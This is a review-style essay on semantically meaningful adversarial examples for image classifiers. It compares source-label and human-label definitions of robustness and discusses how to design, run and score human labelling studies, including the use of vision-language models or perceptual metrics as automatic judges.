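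An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can increase the ten ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. For a typical point this takes a change of about 0.7, and the classifier still labels it "inner" because the coordinates it uses haven't changed. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shrink the other 490 coordinates and increase the ignored ten to compensate, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier now labels it "inner". Ordinary attacks from the inner sphere find no errors, so someone who tested only those points would think the classifier had no flaw.

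Meaningful attacks are therefore evidence that a classifier doesn't change its label before people do, but not that it changes its label soon enough. If a minimal attack ends in an image that people clearly see as a 9, that counts against the classifier, because people must have changed their label first. Images from just before the classifier's label changed are then invariance-based adversarial examples.

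### Training against both errors

On CIFAR-10, allowing large changes to images causes a similar conflict during adversarial training. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows a frog that partly resembles a deer after changes of up to 16/255, but the network must still learn to call it a frog. Doubling the maximum change allowed in training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one network's accuracy on clean images from 81% to 65%.

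Addepalli and colleagues' remedy is to train the network differently on two kinds of altered images. One attack uses LPIPS to stay close to the original image, and the network learns to give these altered images the original's label. For attacks likely to change what people see, the network learns a compromise between its prediction for the original and its prediction for a heavily altered version. This needs no human labels, but it relies on the network's own predictions instead. The researchers also treat budgets of 8/255 as safe, but a labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues later cast doubt on that.

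Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, used human labels on MNIST. Ten people labelled 500 redrawn digits for training, and the test used 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand:

| Training | Accuracy under ordinary attacks | Agreement with people on redrawn digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80% |
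| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial and redrawn digits together | 79% | 71% |

Adversarial training made the network ignore more of the changes that people see, as Jacobsen and colleagues had predicted. Adding the redrawn digits recovered over half of the loss. At one point during the combined training, the scores reached 87% and 76%, so the conflict may be partly avoidable, though Rauter and colleagues identified that point only after seeing the results.

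### Photographs and matched activations

Photo classifiers can also keep the same label when the object in the image changes into something else. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues start with a photo of a goose and change it step by step toward a photo of a terrier. From each step they remove the part that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then make a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looks almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still confidently labels it a goose.

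For an ordinary network, this is partly a familiar weakness, because the final image is so close to the real terrier that it is also an ordinary adversarial example made from the terrier. But the network also stays confident in "goose" along the whole straight line from the goose to the final image, which isn't true of standard attacks. Adversarial training made one of the two networks even more invariant. When Balasubramanian and colleagues mixed the original image with pairs of such final images, that network's average confidence in the original class was 83%, compared with 56% without adversarial training. They didn't ask a panel to label the images.

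Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked people to classify model metamers. A model metamer is an image that causes nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at some stage of a network. The researchers started from noise and adjusted it until the activations matched. The later stages then receive nearly the same input for both images, so the network gives them the same label. People chose among 16 categories, and they did little better than chance on images matched at the last stages of ten standard vision networks. Many of these images looked like noise.

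Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers. This is further evidence that measuring robustness to attacks can't replace testing what a classifier ignores.

Feather and colleagues didn't test a generative classifier like ABS. Such a classifier might do fairly well on their test, since ABS wasn't confident about unrecognisable images in Schott and colleagues' test that started from noise. But rejecting noise is a different ability from noticing that a 4 has become a 9, and the redrawn digits show that ABS often misses such changes.

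When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks tended not to recognise them either, so much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by switching between several networks while making a metamer, which makes the metamer more recognisable.

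## Is a classifier wrong when people relabel the image too?

Jacobsen and colleagues counted it as a mistake when ABS kept its label for a digit after an alteration changed how people read it. They took the human label of the altered image as the right answer, whereas most robustness scores use the source label. Both choices give the same result if people can't see the change, but they often give different results for semantically meaningful attacks.

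Suppose someone alters a 4 until both the classifier and most people say 9. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the competing definitions by what they compare the classifier's new answer with. Let C be the classifier's label, O the correct label, x the original image and x′ the altered one:

| The classifier fails if C(x′) differs from | In the example | Verdict |
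|---|---|---|
| C(x), its own earlier answer | 4 | Wrong |
| O(x), the source label | 4 | Wrong |
| O(x′), the correct label of the altered image | 9, if people decide | Right |

The three definitions agree if the classifier got the original right and the change didn't affect the correct label. Otherwise, even a perfect classifier can score badly. Suppose the inputs are random strings of ten bits, and the correct label is "yes" only if all ten are 1. A classifier that has learned this rule is always right. But an attacker can change its answer by flipping about five bits on average, and the first two definitions count that as a failure.

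The error can also go the other way. If a classifier checks 20 bits when only two of them matter, an attacker has to change about ten bits on average to alter its answer, but never more than three to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the classifier's answer with O(x′).

### One label for every nearby image

The main advantage of the source label is that one human label per test image is enough for any number of attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe this as label propagation, since every image within the budget inherits the label of the original. Anyone can repeat the test without collecting new labels, so a ranking like RobustBench can compare classifiers from different years. Adversarial training has hardly any alternative to the source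 label. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million generated images altered with a ten-step attack, and no panel could have labelled the results.

Goodfellow is one of Gilmer's co-authors, and according to their paper, he and his colleagues had meant the budget as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. They hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems, but so far this doesn't seem to have happened.

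A more principled argument also supports keeping the source label. Someone who reads a smudged form wants to know what the writer wrote, even if the smudge makes it look like something else. If the classifier's job is to recover the original label from a corrupted image, the right answer for the altered 4 is still 4.

The altered image may not contain enough information to recover the original label. Suppose a 4 and a 9 are 2.8 apart in L2 distance, and an attacker can move each image by up to 1.5. The attacker can then turn both into the same image, halfway between them. A classifier that gives one answer per image must get the original label wrong in at least one of the two cases.

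Tramèr and colleagues define the point at which the source label stops being safe. For an image x with label y, it is the size of the smallest change that gives the image a new human label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor "garbage" }

Below ε*, the source label and the human label can differ only if the image has become unreadable. But ε* varies from image to image, and finding it requires asking people, which using the source label was meant to avoid. In the example, the attacker's budget was larger than ε* for that 4, so the classifier was marked wrong even though it gave the same label as people did.

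This also affects the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark. From a small labelling study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels, so a network that always agreed with people would still be marked wrong on those images. They want attacks that produce only images that still fit their original labels.

A budget can also exclude changes that it should cover. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by changing only background pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. These changes far exceed the network's budget of 0.3, so a test with that budget excludes them. A budget large enough to include them would also include images of other digits.

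### Judging by what people see now

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* takes the human label of the altered image as the right answer. If people and the classifier give the image the same label, it "can no longer be called 'adversarial'", so the classifier is right to call the altered 4 a 9. The paper acknowledges that its own success rates aren't measured this way, because they assume that every attacked image still resembles its original class. On SVHN, for example, a white-box attack designed to get past the three checks was counted as successful in 69.0% of attempts, including any with images that people would also have given the target label.

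Golan and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They write that when the budget is large or absent, people and the classifier may agree about the new content, in which case the image is "a valid example of another class". They don't consider this a successful attack.

If human labels determine whether a classifier is wrong, an attacker doesn't need an original image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, count any realistic image as adversarial if the classifier's label differs from the human one. They used a GAN to generate images of a requested digit and searched for images that a classifier labeled as a different digit. The requested digit serves as the source label, but the image may not look like that digit, so they asked five people to label each image, with the option of answering that it was not a legitimate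 digit.

The attack was tested on two MNIST networks with certificates against small changes. For an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the certificates limit any attack's success to 35.0% of digits for one network and 5.8% for the other. All the drawings fooled their network, and most of the five people saw the requested digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of them. For drawings of a 1, those figures fell to 48.3% and 57.3%. Without the human check, about half of the supposed 1s would have been counted as classifier mistakes even though most of the five people didn't see a 1 either.

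In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) extend the definition to images that don't look realistic, as long as people can recognise the class. They trained the GAN itself to fool the classifier. When training put too much weight on this, the images became noticeably unrealistic, and the researchers worried that the correct label might change too. In their main untargeted experiment, people's labels matched the requested digit 80% of the time.

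#### Does the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappear?

Several researchers have argued that a classifier must give up some accuracy to become robust. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, blame the definition. They use a reference classifier, which for images is human vision, and count a change as adversarial only if three things hold:

- The classifier and the reference agreed on the original.
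- The reference gives the altered image the same label as before.
- The classifier doesn't.

They prove that this definition removes the conflict if the reference is the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable label.

In the toy example from Tsipras and colleagues, 10,000 faint features together predict the label almost perfectly, and the attacker shifts all of them. The best possible classifier would then change its label too, so the shift isn't an attack by Suggala and colleagues' definition. But if people can't see the faint features, they keep the old label, and the shift is an attack when human vision is the reference. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can return when the reference isn't the best possible classifier. Their proof therefore shows that a classifier can match people's robustness without losing accuracy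 only if people already make the best use of everything in the image.

Their definition also excludes some mistakes. If people relabel the altered 4 as a 9 but the classifier still labels it a 4, the image isn't adversarial because the reference label has changed. Diochnos and colleagues' preferred definition counts this as an error.

#### Which people, and which question?

Human labels vary more than the formulas imply. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images was weak and varied a lot between people and between images. Some of this agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the limited choice of answers. Agreement fell to nearly chance level once the researchers controlled for such factors.

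If people can answer only 7 or 9, most may choose 9 for an altered 4 that they would otherwise still call a 4. Whether the classifier is right would then depend on which answers people were offered. This is a reason for researchers to be careful about how they ask, but it doesn't make the source label correct for an image that people call a 9 when they can give any answer.

### Can people be wrong too?

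Elsayed and colleagues object to defining adversarial examples by disagreement with people. They point out that if the human label were always right, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition. They instead define adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, whether by a person or a model. Some tasks clearly have a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the question is whether a number is prime, we want the model to give the correct answer even if most people get it wrong.

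The right answer is less clear for an altered image. Elsayed and colleagues note that the image is probably no longer a photograph of any natural scene after the attack, and its real class is hard to define when it doesn't show a real object. They use the source label because people with unlimited time generally still see the original object. Someone who glimpses an altered image of a spider and reports a snake is mistaken by the standard of people who look longer.

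This doesn't help with the altered 4, since people still say it's a 9 however long they look. Elsayed and colleagues say that showing these people are wrong will require a better source of truth than people's visual judgement.

Bartoldson and colleagues mix up the two views. They call the images that people mislabelled "invalid", because the original label no longer fits, but they also say that these images trick people and reveal how brittle human vision is. People who call an altered horse a dog are fooled only if the image still shows a horse rather than a dog, and in that case there is no reason to remove it from the benchmark. Gaziv and colleagues used attacks on robust networks to steer people's answers, and the same question arises of whether those people were fooled.

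Photographs and digits may need different treatment. What stood in front of the camera doesn't depend on who looks at the photograph, so if it was a horse, one can reasonably say that everyone who sees a dog is wrong about where the picture came from. A digit is a sign that people use to communicate. The original writer meant a 4, but didn't draw the bar that now closes the top. If all readers take the result for a 9, it's hard to see what would still make it a 4.

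People may also notice a change without letting it affect their answer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) remark in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that an observer might dismiss such changes as a harmless artifact of the image. Someone can see the faint bar across the top and still conclude that this is a 4 with a smudge. The label people give then depends partly on whether they are asked what the image looks like or what it originally showed.

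### What does the attacker want?

Gilmer and colleagues also define adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, but they think researchers should start from a real attacker's goal. They distinguish attackers by what they can submit. Some are given an image and can only make indistinguishable changes to it, while others can change it visibly as long as they preserve its content. Others can choose any input that doesn't look suspicious, or any input that contains what they want to deliver. The least restricted can submit anything. They couldn't find a convincing real case in which the change had to be indistinguishable.

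One of their examples is cheque fraud. Other researchers had suggested that someone could alter a cheque so that a neural network reads a larger amount than is written on it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that ordinary forgery may work better, because a teller can compare the scanned cheque with the transaction, and the bank will reverse the payment sooner if they don't match.

Suppose an attacker alters a cheque for 400 so that the classifier reads 900. A teller who looks at the cheque will catch the error if the first digit still looks like a 4 to people, but not if it looks like a 9. In the second case, the classifier has read the cheque as well as anyone could, but the bank still loses 500. A better digit classifier wouldn't prevent this, so the bank would have to use other information, such as the amount written in words.

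Someone who wants to get prohibited pictures past a social media site's filter needs people to recognise the prohibited content. If the picture changes so much that people also see it as harmless, the uploader gains nothing by getting it past the filter. The picture may also be made from scratch, like the image spam that Gilmer and colleagues describe, in which case it has no source label and no original to measure its distance from.

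Deflecting an attack is therefore a good defence for the filter but not for the bank. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar example in which an attacker has to get past both a face-recognition system and a human guard. A disguise that fools both is more useful to the attacker than glasses that fool only the system.

### Comparing the verdicts

Here is how the four approaches judge an attack that tries to turn a 4 into a 9:

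| Classifier | People | By source label | By human label | Has the attack caused a mistake? | Useful for cheque fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 4 | Say 4 | Right | Right | No | No |
| Keeps 4 | Split | Right | No agreed answer | Depends on the true class | No |
| Keeps 4 | Say 9 | Right | Wrong | Yes, but whose depends on the true class | Not while a machine reads it |
| Flips to 9 | Say 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes, by the classifier | Until someone checks |
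| Flips to 9 | Split | Wrong | No agreed answer | Depends on the true class | Perhaps |
| Flips to 9 | Say 9 | Wrong | Right | Depends on the true class | Yes |

The verdict by source label depends only on the classifier's output, so it is the same in all three rows where the classifier's label flips. Researchers can therefore compute it without asking people to label the altered image, but they can't use it to distinguish a semantically meaningful attack from an ordinary one.

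In the third row, if the true class is still 4, the classifier is right and the attack has fooled people instead. If the true class is now 9, the classifier has made the invariance-based error that ABS made on the redrawn digits.

For digits, the human label seems the best way to judge what a classifier has learned, since little else could make an image a 9. The source label is a reasonable shortcut when the perturbation budget is too small to change what people see, but a bank couldn't use either label to determine whether its system is secure.

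### When people are divided

The table has no clear verdict for images that split people evenly. If five of ten people read an altered digit as a 4 and five as a 9, a classifier that has to give one label will disagree with half of them whether it outputs 4 or 9. Any rule for settling the tie, such as counting "9" as wrong because the image started as a 4, is only a convention.

If people are evenly divided over whether an image shows a 4 or a 9, an ideal classifier would give each digit a probability of about 50%. Its label could then change from 4 to 9 because the probability of a 9 rose from 49.9% to 50.1%, a negligible difference. Minimal attacks stop at about this point. If people are divided over the images from minimal attacks on ABS, as Schott and colleagues' impression suggests, a near-tie between the two digits is the correct response, even though the usual score counts it as a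 successful attack.

A larger distance to the boundary therefore isn't always better, since a classifier that still labels the image a 4 well past the point where people relabel it isn't sensitive to something people see.

Comparing labels alone also misses differences in confidence. Suppose two classifiers answer 9 for the evenly divided image, one with 51% confidence and the other with 99%. The label is defensible in both cases, but the second classifier is far too confident. An attack that pushes for high confidence can produce such an overconfident answer even when a minimal attack on the same classifier would not.

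Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) avoid the problem in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* by not counting ambiguous images. In the contest they propose, attackers may submit any image, and the classifier labels it "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. The attacker wins only if all the human judges agree that the image is unambiguously one of the two and the classifier confidently labels it as the other. If an altered image of a bird now looks like a bicycle to every judge, the classifier can label it "bicycle" without penalty.

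The classifier may abstain on any attacked image, but it must correctly classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary images, so it can't win by always abstaining. Brown and colleagues give a practical reason for allowing abstention. A home assistant that is uncertain who should receive a private message can ask its owner, but it won't ask if it is confidently wrong.

These rules make the counted mistakes hard to dispute. But a classifier that is 99% sure about an image halfway between a bird and a bicycle is not penalized, because the judges discard the image. To find out whether a classifier is uncertain about the same images as people, researchers have to keep images on which people disagree.

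## How should a human labelling study be run and scored?

Discarding the images that people disagree on can change the result of a labelling study. The result can also depend on which attacked images researchers show, which answers they allow, how many people they ask and how they turn the answers into a score. Two careful teams could therefore attack the same classifier and report quite different levels of agreement between it and people.

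### Which images should people see?

It seems natural to show people only the attacks that fooled the classifier, as Bartoldson and colleagues did. But an attack that leaves the classifier's label unchanged may still have changed what people see, and then the classifier is the one that missed something. People should therefore label a random sample of all attempts. (Some attack programs return the unaltered original when they fail, so researchers may have to save the altered image themselves.)

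Picking images by hand can reverse the result of a labelling study. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* used patterns that look meaningless but that a network classifies as objects with high confidence. For each of ten categories, 100 people picked the most and least convincing of five such images. New participants then chose one of four labels for each image. They agreed with the network more often than chance on the convincing images and less often than chance on the unconvincing ones, although the network was equally confident about both.

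The panel also needs to see unaltered images, because people disagree about some of those too. Half of the images Jacobsen and colleagues showed were ordinary digits. Adding copies with random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation would show how much of the confusion comes from the images being harder to see.

#### Minimal or high-confidence attacks?

Suppose a classifier matches human perception exactly, so that it gives "9" a probability of 70% whenever 70% of people see a 9. Minimal attacks on it would then produce images that divide people about evenly.

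The relabelling rate (the share of successful attacks that people give a new label) now depends mostly on the agreement rule. If a simple majority is enough, chance decides each image and the rate is about 50%. If 14 of 20 people have to agree, the rate is about 6%, which is hard to tell apart from the 0% of an ordinary network whose attacks nobody can see. A rate near 100% wouldn't be a good result either, because people would have changed their label before the classifier did.

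Reporting the share of people who chose the target class for each image is more informative. These shares cluster around one half for the perfectly matched classifier and are close to zero for the ordinary network.

High-confidence attacks are easier to interpret. If the attack continues until the matched classifier gives "9" a probability of 99%, 99% of people should see a 9. Real classifiers are often overconfident, so researchers should first calibrate the classifiers' probabilities on unaltered images, as Golan and colleagues did for their digit classifiers.

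Better still, researchers could save the image at several points along the attack, for example when the classifier's probability for "9" reaches 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, and have people label each one. The classifier is too sensitive to this change if its answers shift before people's do, and not sensitive enough if they shift after.

### What should people be asked?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess a network's label for 48 seemingly meaningless adversarial images. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they chose from all 48 labels, they picked it about 10% of the time, compared with 2% expected by chance.

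The choice of wrong answers also affects the score. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* used ten of the same patterns with four options each. When the three other labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels shared an obvious feature with the image, such as an orange curve, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

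For an altered 4, the options should therefore include all ten digits, "no digit" and "more than one digit". In the capsule study in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, people had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, so even an unreadable image got a digit. If a crop contained several digits, they had to label the one closest to the centre. Letting people rate every class separately, as Golan and colleagues did, covers both unreadable images and images with several digits, but takes longer.

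One of Zhou and Firestone's experiments shows how much the question can shape the answer. They took 100 handwritten digits that an attack had made a network misread, and asked people to choose a digit other than the original. The choices of 89% of participants matched the network's more often than chance. This suggests that the changes weren't completely arbitrary to people, but it can't show that anyone stopped seeing the original digit, because participants couldn't choose it.

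The exact wording of the question may matter less. For the 48 patterns, Zhou and Firestone told one group to think like a machine and asked another what the image was, and the two groups agreed with the network almost equally often. Wording may still matter for an altered 4, because "What does this look like?" and "What did the writer mean?" can have different answers.

#### Should people see the original?

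*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) showed people an object with an invented name next to an altered version, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether the name could apply to both. This works well for measuring how much an object can change before it loses its name. In a relabelling study, though, showing the original digit would give away the source label, and people would judge the change instead of reading the altered digit.

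To keep the original hidden, labellers should also not label the clean version of an image before the attacked one, because they could then recognise it. Bartoldson and colleagues showed their labellers all the attacked images before the clean ones, which avoids this.

Researchers who want to find out what an image shows should let people look at it for as long as they like. A study with a time limit, like the one Elsayed and colleagues ran, tests people's first impressions.

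### How many people have to agree?

The table shows the results for two images under different rules. Four out of five people in the population would call the first image a 9. Half would call the second a 4, and the other half would call it a 9.

| Rule | First image gets the label 9 | Second image gets either label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 | 94% | 100% |
| All of 5 | 33% | 6% |
| At least 7 of 10 | 88% | 34% |
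| At least 14 of 20 | 91% | 12% |

A majority vote among five people always produces a label, even when the image is perfectly ambiguous. Requiring all five to agree avoids this but rejects two thirds of the images that most people would call a 9. Asking more people reduces both problems. With 20 answers per image, requiring 70% agreement separates ambiguous images fairly well from those that most people agree on. Researchers should still publish the individual answers so that others can apply a different rule.

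Careless participants make people seem to disagree more than they do. If one in ten participants clicks on a random digit, five people will all agree on an unambiguous 9 only 62% of the time. *Would you still call this Dax?* included five pairs of unrelated images as attention checks, and nobody failed them. Many people fail such checks in other studies, and *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* had to exclude more than a third of its participants.

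Reznik and colleagues combined four warning signs: answers given in under a second, mistakes on five clear photographs, different answers to a repeated image, and long runs of the same response. They tuned the procedure in a pilot, then applied it unchanged and excluded 4 of 64 people. Fixing the rule in advance matters because researchers may otherwise be tempted to exclude people who disagree with the classifier. For the same reason, the checks should use unaltered images, where the right answer isn't in dispute.

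Confidence ratings can distinguish a guess from a firm answer, but they can't replace a larger panel. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asked people whether a statement follows from a text or an image, and found that they can be confident even when others disagree with them. So even if one person is certain that an altered digit is a 9, half of all people might say 4. Unsure answers are also worth keeping, because Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers often gave the original label even when they reported low confidence.

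### What should the classifier be compared with?

People should label successful attacks on another kind of classifier as well as on the generative one. Without that comparison, finding that people relabel 25% of the successful attacks on a generative classifier is little evidence about generative classifiers. Both classifiers should be attacked with the same method and budget, on the same original images, and should otherwise be as similar as possible. The capsule study came close to this, since its comparison network differed only in having an ordinary layer instead of the capsule layer. But only the capsule network's images had to pass detection checks before people saw them.

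Scoring only the successful attacks can bias a comparison between two classifiers, even when the attack budgets are equal. Suppose the attack fools one classifier on 400 of 1,000 images and the other on 900. The 400 may be the images that are easiest to turn into another class, in which case people would relabel a larger share of them even if both attacks changed every image in the same way. Scoring all 1,000 attempts for both classifiers avoids this bias.

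### Scoring the answers

The traditional score for minimal attacks is the distance an image must move before the classifier changes its label, usually reported as the median over many images. It requires no human labels for the attacked images, but a large distance may mean that the classifier does not respond to changes people can see. Researchers could also measure how far the image must move in the same direction before people change their answer. People will usually appear less sensitive than the classifier in this test, because the attack uses the direction that changes the classifier's label soonest.

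For attacks with a fixed budget, an invented example shows how the scores differ. Someone attacks 1,000 images that the classifier originally got right, and a panel labels all the results:

| | People keep the source label | People choose the target | People are split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| Attack fails | 550 | 50 | 0 |

Robust accuracy, the share of images on which the classifier keeps the source label, is 600/1,000, or 60%. This counts all 400 successful attacks as mistakes, including the 100 for which people give the same answer as the classifier.

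The relabelling rate is 100/400, or 25%. It rises to 40% if we include the 60 split images, and falls to 10% if we divide the 100 relabelled images by all 1,000 attempts. A study should therefore report the denominator. The rate also doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. If the attack fools a classifier only ten times and people relabel five of those images, the rate is 50%, whether or not the classifier detects the changes people see in the other 990 images.

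To correct for this, Bartoldson and colleagues remove successful attacks that no longer fit the source label. In the example, this removes 160 images and raises the accuracy to 600/840, or 71.4%. The classifier is no longer penalised for agreeing with people, but it gets no credit for it. It still gets credit for the 50 failed attacks where people changed their label and the classifier didn't.

Agreement with the human label counts failed and successful attacks equally. People agree on a label for 940 images. The classifier gives the same label on 550 failed attacks and 100 successful ones, so it scores 650/940, or 69.1%.

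#### What happens if nobody labels the failed attacks?

Without labels for the 600 failed attacks, researchers have to assume that people still see the source class in all of them. Agreement would then appear to be 700/940, or 74.5%. Here is the same example with different numbers of relabelled images among the failures:

| Failed attacks that people relabel | Robust accuracy | Relabelling rate | Accuracy after removal | Agreement |
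|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 71.4% | 74.5% |
| 50 | 60% | 25% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| 200 | 60% | 25% | 71.4% | 53.2% |

The rows differ only in the last column. The classifier in the bottom row ignores a change of class that people see in 200 of the 600 failed attacks, but a study of only successful attacks can't distinguish this classifier from the one in the top row.

A study doesn't have to label every failure. If people would change the label on 50 of the 600 failures, a random sample of 150 is usually enough to estimate that number to within about 23 images, or 2.4 percentage points of agreement. But even labelling every failure would miss some blind spots, because they show up only in images made to reveal them, such as Jacobsen and colleagues' redrawn digits.

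#### Adding a noise ceiling

The 69.1% leaves out the 60 split images and treats every agreed label as certain. To include all 1,000 images, researchers can compare the classifier with each person's answers instead. Suppose that on the 940 agreed images, nine out of ten people give the agreed label and the tenth gives the other of the two labels (source or target). On the 60 split images, half choose each. The classifier then matches an average person's answer on

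(650 × 0.9 + 290 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 64.4%

of the images. The best possible classifier always gives the most common answer and reaches

(940 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 87.6%

This is the noise ceiling, the highest agreement with people's answers that any classifier could reach. Two randomly chosen people would agree on 80.1% of the images, so the classifier differs from people considerably more than people differ from each other. The split images don't widen the gap between the classifier and the ceiling, because no classifier could match more than half of the answers on those images.

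Agreement still depends on which images the study includes. Adding a thousand easy, unaltered digits would raise both the score and the ceiling, so researchers should report results for unaltered images, successful attacks and failed attacks separately before combining them. The combined score also needs an error margin that reflects how much it could change with a different panel and different images. Reznik and colleagues estimated theirs by repeatedly resampling both participants and images from their data. Treating all 10,080 answers as independent would have made the result look more certain than it was.

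Average agreement with the network is a better measure than the number of participants who agree more often than chance. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments with 48 labels, about 90% of people agreed with the network by the second measure. But a participant had to match the network on only two of the 48 images to count as agreeing, and according to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 45% of blindfolded participants would also have counted. None of the 335 real participants matched the network on even half of the images.

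### Can an automatic judge replace people?

A study that collects 20 answers for each of 1,000 images needs 20,000 answers, and every new attack needs a new set. Using a model to predict people's answers would greatly reduce this work, but the predictions may be unreliable because models and people tend to differ on attacked images.

#### Vision-language models

Researchers can ask vision-language models the same labelling question they ask people. GPT-4 was the fourth labeller in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. It gave the original label to 44% of the images that had fooled the classifier, compared with about 64% for the average person. Relying on GPT-4 alone would have greatly overstated how many images no longer fit their labels. Only the people also labelled the clean versions, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from GPT-4's difficulty with tiny photographs.

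To estimate human labels well, a model has to make the same mistakes as people, as well as get the same images right. Current models would probably recognise more of the objects than GPT-4, which is now old, but that wouldn't necessarily make them better judges. If a model can still find the horse in an image that every person calls a dog, its answer is useless as an estimate of the human label.

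More recent studies of such judges mostly concern other tasks, but they show what to check. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), thirteen vision-language models labelled sentences, and attaching an irrelevant image changed about 15% of their labels. Their agreement with the human majority was 54.4% without an image and 53.7% or 54.7% with one, because the gains and losses cancelled out. A judge can therefore have a stable overall score while its labels for individual images are unreliable. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, the models' uncertainty only weakly tracked people's, which is a problem if the judge is meant to find ambiguous images.

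An automatic judge did much better in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), matching a human check on 99% of 300 items. However, the judge was given the correct answer to each question and only had to decide whether another model's answer was equivalent. Researchers running a relabelling study can't provide a correct answer, because the right label for the altered image is what they are trying to find out.

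#### Errors in common with the classifier

Random mistakes by the judge would add noise, but mistakes it shares with the classifier make the classifier look better. In the invented example, people keep the source label on 240 successful attacks. If the judge gives a quarter of these the same wrong label as the classifier, the 60 extra matches raise agreement from 69.1% to 75.5%. The attacks would also look more meaningful than they are, since the relabelling rate would rise from 25% to 40%.

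*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* selected 20 images that ten networks labelled confidently and mostly agreed on. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. One of these networks, used to judge another, would have confirmed nearly all of its mistakes. Vision-language models are also sensitive to altered images, and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) warns that judges built on them can inherit this weakness.

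#### Learned distances

Learned perceptual distances, such as LPIPS, compare the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for two images. To test such a distance, researchers usually show people a reference image and two others, and ask which of the two is more similar to the reference. The distance is right if it is smaller for the image people chose.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested several such distances under attack. DreamSim, one of the best, agreed with people on 96.2% of comparisons in the NIGHTS dataset, but on only 0.5% after an attack changed each pixel value of the reference image by at most 4/255. Croce and colleagues also built distances from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. The most robust of these agreed with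 people on 87.2% of comparisons under the same attack, and was nearly as good as DreamSim when there was no attack.

On BAPPS, a dataset of small image patches with various distortions, none of the distances tested stayed much above 30% under attack. This result is more worrying for a labelling study because attacked images are also distorted.

These attacks targeted the distance itself, whereas the attacks in a labelling study target the classifier. The judge would fail only if the same change also happened to fool it, so 0.5% is a worst case. This worst case is more realistic if the classifier and the judge are built on the same pretrained network.

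Even a reliable distance doesn't provide a label, so researchers have to compare the image with labelled examples, as Croce and colleagues did to detect pornographic images. Their filter based on DreamSim recognised 95.6% of them, but only 5.4% after an attack with a budget of 8/255. With one of the robust versions of CLIP, the filter recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after it.

#### Gradients that look meaningful

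Some researchers look for recognisable shapes in a classifier's gradients, or in images made by following them, and take these as a sign of human-like perception. Croce and colleagues changed a grey image until its CLIP embedding resembled that of a photograph. The result showed the photograph's content when they used an adversarially trained CLIP, but was noise when they used the original.

Looking for recognisable shapes in a network's gradients gives useful evidence about which features it responds to, and takes almost no effort. But someone still has to decide whether the shapes are recognisable, usually a researcher who knows what they are supposed to be. A gradient that points toward a 9 also doesn't show how far the image must move in that direction before people see a 9.

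#### Using judges and people together

A judge trained on human answers may do better than one trained on ordinary labels. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, such training improved networks' predictions of people's answers on ambiguous digits by about 20 percentage points. However, the test digits came from the same procedure as the training digits, so the improvement may not carry over to images from a different attack.

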